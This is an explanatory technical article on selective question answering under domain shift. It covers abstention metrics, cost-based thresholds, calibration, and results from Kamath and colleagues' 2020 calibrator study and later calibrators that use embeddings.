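# Selective question answering and abstention under domain shift

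## What selective question answering is and how it is measured

Selective question answering is question answering in which the system may decline to answer. For each question, the system produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the user sees the answer; otherwise, the user sees a refusal such as "I don't know". With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers are right. The general technique is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (Kamath, 2020) traces it to 1957, when C. K. Chow gave a character-recognition system a way to reject ambiguous input, and lists later uses in chemistry, finance and medical diagnosis.

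The simplest confidence score is MaxProb, the probability that a model gives its top answer. A developer can also train a calibrator, a separate model that predicts whether the answer is right. For a language model, another option is P(True), where the developer shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true" as the score. Some language models have been trained to write "I don't know" themselves, without an outside score. Under all of these abstention rules, a system declines to answer because that particular system would probably be wrong, which is different from declining because nobody could answer the question from the text supplied.

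Developers build an abstention rule using the questions they have, but users then ask different ones. Whether the rule still works on those questions depends on the measure of success, and researchers use several.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system receives N questions, answers A of them and gets E of those wrong, its coverage is A/N and its risk is E/A.

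Neither coverage nor risk means much alone. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those, and another that answers 80% and is right on 90%. Out of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison measures the risk of both models at the same coverage.

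Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk values. Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC, or AUC in several papers) is the risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret it as the expected risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

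A score that sorts answers at random gives a flat curve on average, at the model's overall error rate R. A perfect score puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one, so risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − R, then equals (x − (1 − R))/x at coverage x. The area under this curve is R + (1 − R) ln(1 − R). For a model that errs on 38.13% of questions, Kamath gives the lowest possible area as 8.43 on a scale of 100. AURC therefore depends on both the model's accuracy and how well the score sorts its answers, so a more accurate model can lower AURC even if the score sorts answers no better.

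The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also weights confident mistakes heavily. In a test of 1,000 questions, an error on the most confident answer adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place, because the early error is counted when the average includes very few answers. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this as a flaw. Their alternative divides the wrong answers by all questions, including those the system declined, which reduces the difference between the same two errors to a factor of two. This change altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets, so a narrow win on AURC is weak evidence that a method is better.

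Coverage at 80% accuracy is the largest share of questions that a system can answer while getting at least 80% of those answers right. The evaluator uses the correct answers to the test questions to find the loosest threshold that still meets this target. A developer who has to set the threshold in advance doesn't have those answers.

The last common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC measures only how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and Traub and colleagues object that it leaves out the underlying model's accuracy. The choice between the ROC curve (the curve whose area is AUROC) and the risk-coverage curve matters less when two models are equally accurate. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty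 Estimation*, Ding and colleagues (2019) proved that, in this case, one model's ROC curve is better throughout if and only if its risk-coverage curve is also better throughout.

### When declining pays

None of these measures determines the best threshold, which depends on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs a help desk $10, handing the question to a person costs $2, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs an average of 10 × (1 − p) dollars. This is less than $2 when p is above 0.8, so the system should answer above that threshold and decline below it.

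Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), is to decline when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. The decision depends only on which side of the cutoff p falls, so with a cutoff of 0.8 it is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, restate the rule as an exam instruction for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the preprint), and 9 at 0.9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where declining never scores better than guessing. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to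 Abstain?*, use the same scheme on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and declining earns 0. A system that always declines scores zero, so any system with a negative total would have scored higher by declining every question.

Developers who cannot assign a numerical penalty to errors may instead fix the highest risk they will accept and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to order the questions by their true chance of error and answer only those below a cutoff, deciding at random for ties at the cutoff if necessary. Any score that preserves this order is enough. For a target risk or a target coverage, the right cutoff depends on the mix of questions that arrive.

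### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Good ranking means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Good calibration means that scores match the probability of being right, so about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

Good ranking and good calibration can each occur without the other. Kamath describes a test set in which the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but the calibration is poor because an answer scored just above the highest-scoring error is as certain to be right as one scored 0.95. Conversely, a system that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't rank the answers at all.

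Risk-coverage curves and AUROC depend only on how the scores are ranked, so squaring or halving every score changes neither. Chow's rule with a stated cost needs accurate probabilities, at least near the cutoff, and loses its guarantee when they are not accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that a single cutoff does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate cutoffs for different classes of data.

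### What "domain" means here

The source domain is the data the answering model learnt from, and the target domain is the unfamiliar data it is tested on. There may also be a known outside domain, which is other data that the developer can use to build the abstention rule.

In practice a domain is nearly always a dataset. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), which introduced the problem to language processing, states in a footnote that it counts each of its six datasets as a domain. The paper's descriptions of the datasets show that this usage is loose. SQuAD consists of questions that paid workers wrote while looking at a Wikipedia passage. Natural Questions also uses Wikipedia passages, and they are about as long (an average of 153 tokens, which are words or parts of words, against 137 for SQuAD), but its questions are real Google searches. TriviaQA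 and SearchQA count as two domains even though both pair quiz questions with snippets from web searches, averaging 784 and 749 tokens. NewsQA differs from SQuAD in subject matter, passage length and the way the questions were produced.

In a results table, "domain shift" can mean a new topic, a new style of question, longer passages or different annotation practices, and it usually means several of these at once. An abstention rule that still works when moved from TriviaQA to SearchQA has passed a much easier test than one that still works when moved to HotpotQA, where the questions require facts from two linked paragraphs. The term is even less precise for large language models, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data. Terven and colleagues say they cannot rule out that their model's training data included the test questions. In such work, the unfamiliar domain is often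 just one that researchers did not use to fit the abstention rule.

### A score that ranks well in each domain and badly in the mixture

Take two domains with 100 questions each. In both, half the answers have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.6. The accuracies differ:

| Domain | Score | Questions | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 50 | 96% | 2 |
| Familiar | 0.6 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
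| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.6 | 50 | 45% | 27.5 |

The numbers are made up, except for two at a score of 0.6. The 80% for familiar questions and the 45% for unfamiliar ones are roughly what Kamath and colleagues measured for a model trained on SQuAD.

Within each domain, answers scored 0.9 are right more often than answers scored 0.6. But a real system's traffic would mix the domains. With a threshold of 0.9, the system answers 100 of the 200 questions and makes 2 + 15 = 17 errors, a risk of 17% at 50% coverage. If it answered the 100 familiar questions instead, it would make 2 + 10 = 12 errors, a risk of 12% at the same coverage. The threshold gives a higher risk because the score ranks the unfamiliar answers at 0.9, which are right 70% of the time, above the familiar answers at 0.6, which are right 80% of the time.

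This failure lies in how the scores rank the pooled questions, so changing the threshold does not fix it. With these scores, the system can answer either the top 100 questions at 17% risk or all 200 at about 27%, and no threshold gives coverage in between. If the scores ranked the four groups by their actual accuracy, the system could answer 150 questions at 18% risk. Coverage at 80% accuracy would rise from 50% to 75%, and AUROC on the mixture from 0.63 to 0.76, without changing the model or its answers.

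Ordinary recalibration does not help either. Pooling the 200 questions and correcting the scores would change 0.9 to 0.83 and 0.6 to 0.625. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but they leave the questions in the same order. Improving the order requires information that separates the two groups of questions scored 0.9, such as passage length or another sign of where a question came from. A milder form of the problem occurs in medical imaging. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports AURC separately for five splits of its data, each with its own rescaling of the confidence scores, and warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five.

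### A threshold that does not carry over

The same table shows a second failure. A developer who has only familiar questions sees 4% risk at a threshold of 0.9 and ships the system. If users then ask only unfamiliar questions, the risk at that threshold is 30%.

In this case, the accuracy that goes with a given score has changed, but the ranking is still sound. There is only one domain at test time, answers scored 0.9 are still better than those scored 0.6, and AUROC is 0.63, compared with 0.69 on the familiar questions. AURC, AUROC and coverage at 80% accuracy can all fail to reveal this problem, because none of them uses the threshold the developer chose. Some labelled questions from the new domain would show that a score of 0.9 now means 70% accuracy, and the developer could then raise the threshold, or switch the system off for that domain if no threshold is good enough. The same labels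 would not fix the mixture as long as a single threshold on the old score had to serve both domains.

Even with recent language models, a confidence threshold calibrated on one dataset can fail on another. Terven and colleagues trained a component to predict whether answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, were right, and calibrated it on TriviaQA. On new TriviaQA questions, the system answered 30.9% of the time at 14.5% risk, compared with 20.2% at 23.0% risk when it used the model's own calibrated P(True) score. On NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions without passages, its total score was negative, which is worse than the zero earned by always declining. This can happen only if, at one or both of the thresholds tested, its answers were right less often than the threshold requires. Some of the shortfall may come from grading by exact match, which marks a valid answer wrong when its wording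 is missing from the reference list.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA for open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and applied the result to PopQA, which has questions about both famous and obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, this performed worse than a one-line prompt telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain", even though that prompt made the models abstain about 91% of the time.

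### Why refusing every unfamiliar question is too cautious

Both failures come from unfamiliar questions, so a blunt remedy is to detect those questions and refuse them all. In the example, this gives 12% risk at 50% coverage, compared with 17% for the raw score. But the system can then never answer more than the familiar half. If the requirement is 80% accuracy, it could also answer the 50 unfamiliar questions with a score of 0.9 and still be 82% accurate overall. Refusing them avoids 15 wrong answers but loses 35 right ones.

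Whether refusing every unfamiliar question is a mistake depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. Under Chow's rule, blanket refusal is correct with a cutoff of 0.75, because every unfamiliar question in the table falls below it, but is a mistake with a cutoff of 0.65. Real scores take more than two values, though, and an unfamiliar dataset usually has some questions that the model answers very reliably. Blanket refusal gives up those answers at any cutoff.

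Abstaining on unfamiliar questions can greatly reduce coverage, because the model may be able to answer many of them. Kamath and colleagues' SQuAD-trained model correctly answered 40% to 48% of questions in four of the five unfamiliar datasets, and 18% in the fifth. When they used a detector's estimate that a question came from SQuAD as the confidence score, coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 48.2% for MaxProb, even though MaxProb was overconfident.

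## The 2020 experiment with a learned calibrator on unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator as an alternative to both MaxProb and blanket refusal, without changing the question answering model. Developers can't collect examples of questions that nobody foresaw, so the researchers tested whether examples from another unfamiliar domain would work instead.

### The source, the known outside domain and the target

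The experiment uses extractive question answering, in which the model receives a passage and a question and picks out a stretch of the passage as its answer. The researchers trained BERT-base, a language model from Google, on the source domain, SQuAD, for two passes through the data. The other five datasets are NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. In each run, one of these five is the known outside domain, from which the developer has 2,000 labelled examples, and another is the target domain, from which the developer has none. The main results are averages over all 5 × 4 = 20 pairings.

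The test set has 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 questions from the target domain. In the paper's notation, the test distribution is α × source + (1 − α) × target, with α = 1/2. The input has no label showing which domain a question came from.

The datasets came from a 2019 competition described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019). The organisers had converted them to a common format in which the passage always contains the answer, and had cut every passage off after 800 tokens. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles and punctuation. Every question in the main test was answerable. In a side test, neither MaxProb nor the calibrator was very good at identifying unanswerable questions.

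The researchers kept only the HotpotQA questions that the dataset labels "hard", to focus on those that need several steps of reasoning. Kamath adds in her thesis that, without this filter, the calibrator would have trained on much easier HotpotQA questions than those in the test. The SQuAD-trained model got 60.0% of the unfiltered training questions right, but only 44.8% of the validation questions, which are all hard.

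### How the calibrator works

The calibrator is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the training examples. Each tree puts a question through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the passage is longer than some number of tokens, and then estimates the chance that the answer is right. The forest averages these estimates.

For each question, the calibrator receives seven numbers:

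- the length of the passage
- the length of the predicted answer
- the probabilities of the model's five most likely answers (five numbers)

The calibrator does not receive the words of the question or the passage, but the five probabilities hold more information than MaxProb alone. For example, if the top answer has a probability of 0.50, MaxProb is 0.50 whether the next answer has 0.45 or 0.05. The top two answers are nearly tied in the first case, while the top answer is a clear favourite in the second.

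To build the training set, the researchers ran the SQuAD-trained model on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 known outside questions, and labelled each answer right or wrong. The SQuAD questions had to be new to the model, because it would be unusually accurate on its own training questions and the calibrator would learn to overestimate its accuracy. The researchers used another 400 questions from each dataset to choose the forest's settings, and repeated the procedure over 10 random splits of the data. They also tried logistic regression and a small neural network instead of the forest, and both did slightly worse.

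At test time, the calibrator's output replaces MaxProb as the confidence score. The answers stay the same, so any improvement comes from ranking them better.

The experiment included two other ways to use the same amount of data. One was to train the calibrator on 3,200 SQuAD questions and no outside ones. The other was to add the 2,000 outside examples to the answering model's training data and then use MaxProb.

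### What the calibrator gained

| Abstention rule | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, answering model also trained on known outside data | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known outside data | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible with the SQuAD-trained model | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

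The last row follows from the model's accuracy. Averaged over the target datasets, the model answers 59.9% of the mixed test questions correctly. A perfect confidence score would rank all the correct answers above the wrong ones, so wrong answers would reach a fifth of the answers given at 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9% coverage.

The calibrator trained on both kinds of data answers about 630 more of the 8,000 test questions than MaxProb does at the same accuracy. This closes 29% of the gap between MaxProb's coverage and the best possible coverage. At 90% accuracy, the calibrator closes only 18% of the gap.

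The paper's main claim is that outside data helps even when it comes from a different domain than the test questions. In this table, outside data accounts for the smaller part of the gain. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD raises coverage by 5.4 points, and replacing half of its training questions with outside ones adds another 2.4.

*Know When To Abstain*, a Stanford course project by Xie and Wang that Robin Jia mentored, repeated the design with another type of tree-based calibrator and 20 features. These included question length and 12 measures of how strongly BERT's first layer connects the question to the passage, but not passage length. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 50.2% for MaxProb, 51.3% for a calibrator trained only on SQuAD, and 57.7% for one trained on SQuAD and outside data. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on outside data, unlike in the first experiment. A calibrator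 trained on outside data alone reached 48.7%, worse than MaxProb. In both experiments, a mixture was the best training set, and the total gains were similar (7.8 and 7.5 points). How much of the gain requires outside data seems to depend on the calibrator's features.

In both experiments, 2,000 outside examples also helped more when used to train a calibrator than when added to the answering model's training set. In Kamath and colleagues' version, adding the examples to BERT's training raised coverage from 48.2% to 51.8%, but the ranking of answers seems to have hardly improved. MaxProb's AURC fell by 0.93, while the best possible AURC fell by 0.81 because the model was more accurate. The gap between them, which reflects how well the score sorts the answers, only shrank from 10.90 to 10.78.

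The extra training mostly improved BERT's accuracy on the dataset the examples came from. Training on 2,000 SearchQA examples raised accuracy on SearchQA from 18% to 60%, perhaps because its questions are *Jeopardy!* clues, which are phrased as statements. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 43% to 44% whichever of the other four datasets supplied the examples, slightly below the 45% of the model trained on SQuAD alone. The calibrator still did better when the researchers varied the amount of known outside data, but it does worse if the developer has labelled questions from the target domain itself.

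### Averaging over 30 versions of the network

The researchers also tested test-time dropout, a source of confidence scores that takes more computation. Dropout randomly switches off some of a neural network's units. Developers normally use it only during training, but leaving it on afterwards produces a slightly different network on every run. The researchers ran each question through BERT 30 times with dropout on and recorded the probability of the original answer each time.

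Scoring answers by the average of these 30 probabilities gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, higher than the ordinary calibrator's 56.1%, and required no calibrator or outside data. Scoring them by negative variance, on the theory that a stable probability is a trustworthy one, gave only 24.5%. A likely reason is that an answer that gets about 0.2 on every run has little variance, so it ranks highly even though it is probably wrong.

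A calibrator can use the averaged probabilities as features, with the variance as an eighth feature. This version gave the best result in the paper, with 60.0% coverage at 80% accuracy and 35.0% at 90%. Without a calibrator, the averaged probability from the model with extra outside training nearly matched it at 80% accuracy, with 59.6% coverage, but reached only 30.4% at 90%. With dropout, then, a separate calibrator helps mainly when the accuracy target is strict.

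All of these gains require running the answering model 30 times per question instead of once. They also require access to the network's internals, which developers who use a model through an online interface usually lack. Without dropout, the random forest needs only the model's output probabilities and two lengths, and the paper uses this version in its remaining analyses.

### The extra answers are to familiar questions

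MaxProb falls on unfamiliar questions, but accuracy falls much further. At a MaxProb of 0.6, an answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% on the outside datasets, so any threshold that accepts these SQuAD answers also accepts the less accurate answers from the outside datasets.

Part of this difference comes from grading. SQuAD's test questions list several acceptable answers, while its training questions list only one, so the model is marked correct more often than its probabilities imply. When the researchers graded SQuAD answers against a single reference, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD. It remained overconfident on the outside datasets, so the multiple references explain only the underconfidence on SQuAD.

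The calibrator gives lower scores to outside questions and narrows the difference between the two groups. Kamath and colleagues report the mix of questions that each rule answers at 80% accuracy, and multiplying by total coverage gives the approximate share of each domain that it answers:

| At 80% overall accuracy | MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered | 59% | 76% |
| Accuracy on those | 92.5% | 89.1% |
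| Target questions answered | 37% | 36% |
| Accuracy on those | 58.0% | 59.6% |

The calibrator answers nearly the same number of outside questions as MaxProb. Almost all of its extra answers are to SQuAD questions that MaxProb declined, which reduces the outside share of all answers from 38% to 32%. The paper describes this as abstaining more on outside questions. Overconfident answers to outside questions lower overall accuracy, so MaxProb needs a strict threshold to stay at 80%, which also blocks many sound answers to familiar questions. The calibrator ranks those familiar answers above the doubtful outside ones.

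Someone who asks only unfamiliar questions benefits little. Under either rule, about 40% of the answers they receive are wrong, even though the system as a whole meets its target of 80% accuracy.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the proportions of the mixture. They varied α from all SQuAD to all outside questions, in the calibrator's training data as well as in the test. The calibrator's advantage in AURC was largest when the two sources were mixed and close to zero at both ends. Xie and Wang give figures for their own calibrator, which they trained on a mixture each time:

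| Test questions | AURC, MaxProb | AURC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Half SQuAD, half target | 20.25 | 18.23 |
| SQuAD only | 6.58 | 6.41 |
| Target only | 44.13 | 44.18 |

On unfamiliar questions alone, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 10.0% with MaxProb to 7.2% with the calibrator. The calibrator improves the ranking of familiar questions relative to unfamiliar ones but barely improves the ranking within either group. It therefore helps when a score ranks questions well within each domain but badly across domains. A system that moves entirely to a new domain doesn't have this problem, so the calibrator doesn't help it.

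### Which datasets help each other

Kamath and colleagues found that the calibrator beat MaxProb in all 20 pairings, with the largest gains when the known outside domain resembled the target. TriviaQA examples helped on SearchQA and vice versa, which is unsurprising because both use web search snippets as passages. NewsQA, the only other dataset with passages from outside Wikipedia, also helped on both.

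In Xie and Wang's results, a calibrator trained on a good substitute dataset did almost as well as one trained on the target dataset. With TriviaQA as the target, coverage at 80% accuracy was 55.8% for MaxProb, 67.1% for a calibrator trained on SearchQA examples, and 67.7% for one trained on TriviaQA. Even HotpotQA, the least helpful substitute, raised coverage to 65.4%. For a target like TriviaQA, having some outside data matters more than which outside dataset is used.

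HotpotQA was the one target for which no other dataset helped much in Kamath and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that the cause is HotpotQA's unusual focus on questions that combine facts from two paragraphs. Xie and Wang's results make this explanation less convincing. Their coverage on the mixture with HotpotQA rose from 35.4% with MaxProb to 49.1% with TriviaQA as the known outside domain, close to the 49.8% with HotpotQA's own examples. Natural Questions helped least, at 43.8%. The questions were just as hard to reason through in both experiments, so the small gains in Kamath and colleagues' experiment must come at least partly from the calibrator's features.

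The original calibrator may have had trouble distinguishing HotpotQA from SQuAD because their passages are relatively close in length, averaging 232 and 137 tokens, compared with 599 for NewsQA. HotpotQA's questions are more distinctive, averaging 22 tokens to SQuAD's 11, and Xie and Wang's calibrator received question length as a feature. That feature alone can't explain the whole difference, since removing it lowered their average coverage by only 0.4 points, while removing the 12 attention features lowered it by 3.9.

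Kamath also tried question length but dropped it because it lowered average coverage from 56.1% to 55.9%. Her explanation is that length can have opposite effects on difficulty in different datasets. A long SQuAD question may be easier because it has more words to match against the passage, while a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions in a way that a SQuAD-trained model can't handle. Adding word overlap between the question and the passage lowered coverage further, to 55.5%.

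### Right answers marked wrong

For each of two pairings, the researchers also examined a random 100 of the 1,000 most overconfident errors (wrong answers with high scores) and a random 100 of the 1,000 most underconfident ones (right answers with low scores).

With NewsQA as the known outside domain and TriviaQA as the target, 62% of the apparently overconfident errors were answers that a person would accept. The model had given a valid alternative, or had selected slightly more or less of the passage than the reference answer did. With HotpotQA as the target, the share was 34%. These percentages cover only the most confident errors, where grading mistakes are likely to be concentrated, so they can't be applied to all answers marked wrong. Grading mistakes still affect the measured risk, because confident errors weigh heavily in AURC and a calibrator is penalized for giving a high score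 to an acceptable answer. Kamath notes that listing several acceptable answers in the other datasets, as SQuAD does, would remove most of these mistakes.

Some of the underconfident errors are also not clear mistakes. On TriviaQA, 45% of them involved passages where the reader has to connect distant mentions of the same thing. In one example, the reader has to link "the tire company" to Michelin, which the passage names many words earlier. Passages in SQuAD and NewsQA seldom require links this long. In another 25% of the TriviaQA cases, the passage lacked enough evidence for the answer. TriviaQA's makers paired questions with search results automatically, so a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer, and a low score is reasonable in such cases.

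On HotpotQA, 65% of the underconfident errors were questions where only one phrase in the passage could plausibly be the answer. If the question asks for a length and the passage mentions only one, a model can choose it without the two-step reasoning that the question was meant to test. Kamath and colleagues consider low confidence justified in these cases. That is a fair comment on the model's reasoning, but coverage and risk depend only on whether the answer was right, and abstaining here withheld a correct answer from the user.

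### Whether passage length predicts error or identifies the dataset

To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed them from the calibrator and retrained it:

| Features removed | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.1% |
| Top probability | 55.5% |
| Length of the predicted answer | 55.7% |
| Second to fifth probabilities | 54.3% |
| Passage length | 51.7% |
| All five probabilities | 24.6% |

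The calibrator relies mostly on the probabilities, though no single one is essential because the others carry much of the same information. Passage length is the most valuable single feature. Without it, the calibrator loses 4.4 of the 7.8 points it gained over MaxProb.

According to the paper, passage length might help because longer passages contain more candidate answers and because passage length differs greatly between datasets. If long passages cause errors, a developer can expect the feature to remain useful on almost any new data. If passage length only identifies the dataset, it helps when unfamiliar questions come with passages of an unfamiliar length.

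Long passages could plausibly produce overconfidence in any dataset because they contain more candidate answers. A passage of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 possible stretches of text, which is about 9,500 for the average SQuAD passage and 308,000 for the average TriviaQA one. BERT can take in only 512 tokens at a time, so in the baseline system for the 2019 competition, Fisch and colleagues cut longer passages into overlapping windows and kept the highest-scoring answer from any of them. When the system picks the maximum from more candidates, a spurious answer has more chances to score highly.

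The calibrator trained only on SQuAD offers some indirect support for this view. It raised coverage by 5.4 points, even though its training data contained no other dataset to identify. Xie and Wang's equivalent, which lacked passage length, raised coverage by only 1.1 points. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator may have learnt from SQuAD's own longer passages that errors are more common when passages are long. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and Kamath and colleagues did not test the SQuAD-only version without passage length, so its other features might account for its gain.

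The results on single-domain tests are evidence against the idea that long passages cause errors in general. If they did, a calibrator that uses passage length should also sort the questions within a dataset better than MaxProb does. Its near-zero advantage at both ends of the mixture suggests that it hardly does. However, passage length may vary too little within some datasets to help. SearchQA passages average 749 tokens under a limit of 800, so most must be close to the limit. The histograms in *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) show that some datasets in the collection have mainly short passages, some have mainly long ones, and the rest have both.

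*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) tested this more directly by applying a calibrator with the same seven features to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, again trained on SQuAD. It measured the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage, so higher is better. On TriviaQA alone, the calibrator scored 76.6 and MaxProb 76.7, even though the calibrator had trained on 500 TriviaQA questions. On a mixture of SQuAD and TriviaQA, with HotpotQA as the known outside domain, the calibrator scored 91.4 and MaxProb 88.7.

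The same paper also used SQuAD-Adv, an outside dataset that closely resembles SQuAD. It keeps SQuAD's questions but adds one misleading sentence to the end of each passage, which makes the model err more often but barely changes the passage's length. On a mixture of SQuAD and SQuAD-Adv, MaxProb scored 85.0, a calibrator with TriviaQA as its outside training data scored 85.6, and one with HotpotQA scored 86.1. The paper attributes these small gains to features such as passage length, which can't separate the two datasets well. A calibrator trained on examples from SQuAD-Adv reached 88.8, so the features were of some use there, but what the calibrator learnt from the other outside datasets mostly failed to carry over.

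Xie and Wang tested how much their calibrator would improve if it were told whether each question came from SQuAD, which no deployed system would know. Coverage rose from 57.7% to 60.7% at 80% accuracy and from 30.8% to 39.1% at 90%. They also tried a simpler rule that used MaxProb for SQuAD questions and gave every outside question a score of zero. At 90% accuracy, this rule covered 37.9% of questions, well above the ordinary calibrator. The 58.3% coverage they report for this rule at 80% accuracy is hard to interpret, because a system that refused every outside question could answer at most half of the test set. The result at 90% still shows that identifying the dataset helps a lot in this kind of test, and that the calibrator's ordinary features identify it only partially.

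Passage length seems to have worked mainly as a marker of the dataset. It may also be a weak sign of error, but that would not explain why the calibrator's advantage appears in mixtures and almost disappears within a single domain. The choice of datasets also made length a useful marker, because all five outside datasets have longer passages than SQuAD on average, and three of them have passages more than four times as long. Kamath and colleagues did not test on the datasets from the 2019 competition with very short passages, such as QAMR, which averages 25 tokens, and RelationExtraction, which averages 30. If a calibrator had learnt to lower its scores for long passages, passage length would not lead it to lower them on these datasets, however unfamiliar the questions were.

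## Calibrators that read the question as well as the confidence score

The 2020 calibrator used the length of the passage but not its words. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) added a numerical summary of the question and passage, so the calibrator could also learn which kinds of text the answering model tends to get wrong.

### Turning the text into features

The answering model was again BERT trained on SQuAD. BERT represents each token of its input as a list of 768 numbers and recalculates the list in every layer, so the final list reflects the words around the token. Normally, the system uses these final lists only to choose where the answer starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each of the 768 numbers over all tokens in the question and passage, which gave 768 features, together called an embedding. Texts that BERT processes in similar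 ways get similar embeddings, even if their lengths differ.

Averaging BERT's token vectors loses a lot of detail. A SQuAD passage has about twelve times as many tokens as its question, so the average mostly reflects the passage, although the passage tokens' vectors also depend on the question.

The calibrator is a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It learns from examples labelled right or wrong, as in the 2020 work. The researchers trained one version on the embedding alone and another on the embedding plus 17 older features (the seven from the seven-feature calibrator and ten from test-time dropout).

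According to the paper, an embedding can help the calibrator identify questions about rare entities and questions that share few words with their passage. This is plausible, because a model that matches words between question and passage has less evidence in such cases, and its top probability may not fall enough to reflect this. But none of the paper's experiments tests either kind of question separately, and when Kamath gave her calibrator a direct measure of word overlap, coverage fell.

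A further version adds a second embedding. The researchers translated the passage into French and back into English, ran the reworded passage and the original question through BERT, and appended the new averages to the feature list. They also tried rewording the question instead, for example from "When did Edward return?" to "When did Edward come back?". Rewording both at once gave no further gain, and German worked about as well as French. Of 100 reworded questions they checked by hand, 71 kept their meaning, 12 changed it, and 17 were hard to judge.

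Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewording gives the calibrator more information about each example. Rewording may also reveal instability, since BERT's answer may depend on the exact phrasing if a mild change of wording moves the embedding a long way. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The method requires two translations and another run of the answering model for every question.

### Coverage on unseen datasets

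The researchers took 4,000 questions from each of the six datasets used in 2020. They trained one calibrator on SQuAD and HotpotQA and another on SQuAD and Natural Questions, then tested each on new questions from its two training datasets and on the other four datasets. Unlike the 2020 test, the test on the other four datasets contains no SQuAD questions.

The last column below divides the gain over MaxProb on unseen datasets by the gain on familiar ones.

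| Features | Coverage at 80% accuracy, familiar datasets | Coverage at 80% accuracy, unseen datasets | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on SQuAD and HotpotQA** | | | |
| MaxProb | 38.4% | 38.3% | – |
| Older features | 40.9% | 39.7% | 56% |
| Embedding | 43.1% | 41.6% | 70% |
| Embedding and older features | 43.3% | 42.7% | 90% |
| The same, with back-translated passage | 44.3% | 43.9% | 95% |
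| **Trained on SQuAD and Natural Questions** | | | |
| MaxProb | 49.2% | 45.9% | – |
| Older features | 53.4% | 51.5% | 133% |
| Embedding | 57.8% | 54.3% | 98% |
| Embedding and older features | 59.1% | 56.5% | 107% |
| The same, with back-translated passage | 60.7% | 57.6% | 102% |

By this measure, nearly all of the gain from the fullest calibrator carries over to unseen datasets. Adding the embedding to the older features raises coverage on unseen datasets by 3.0 and 5.0 points. The back-translated passage adds another 1.2 and 1.1 points. Rewording the question instead slightly lowers coverage on unseen datasets in both cases.

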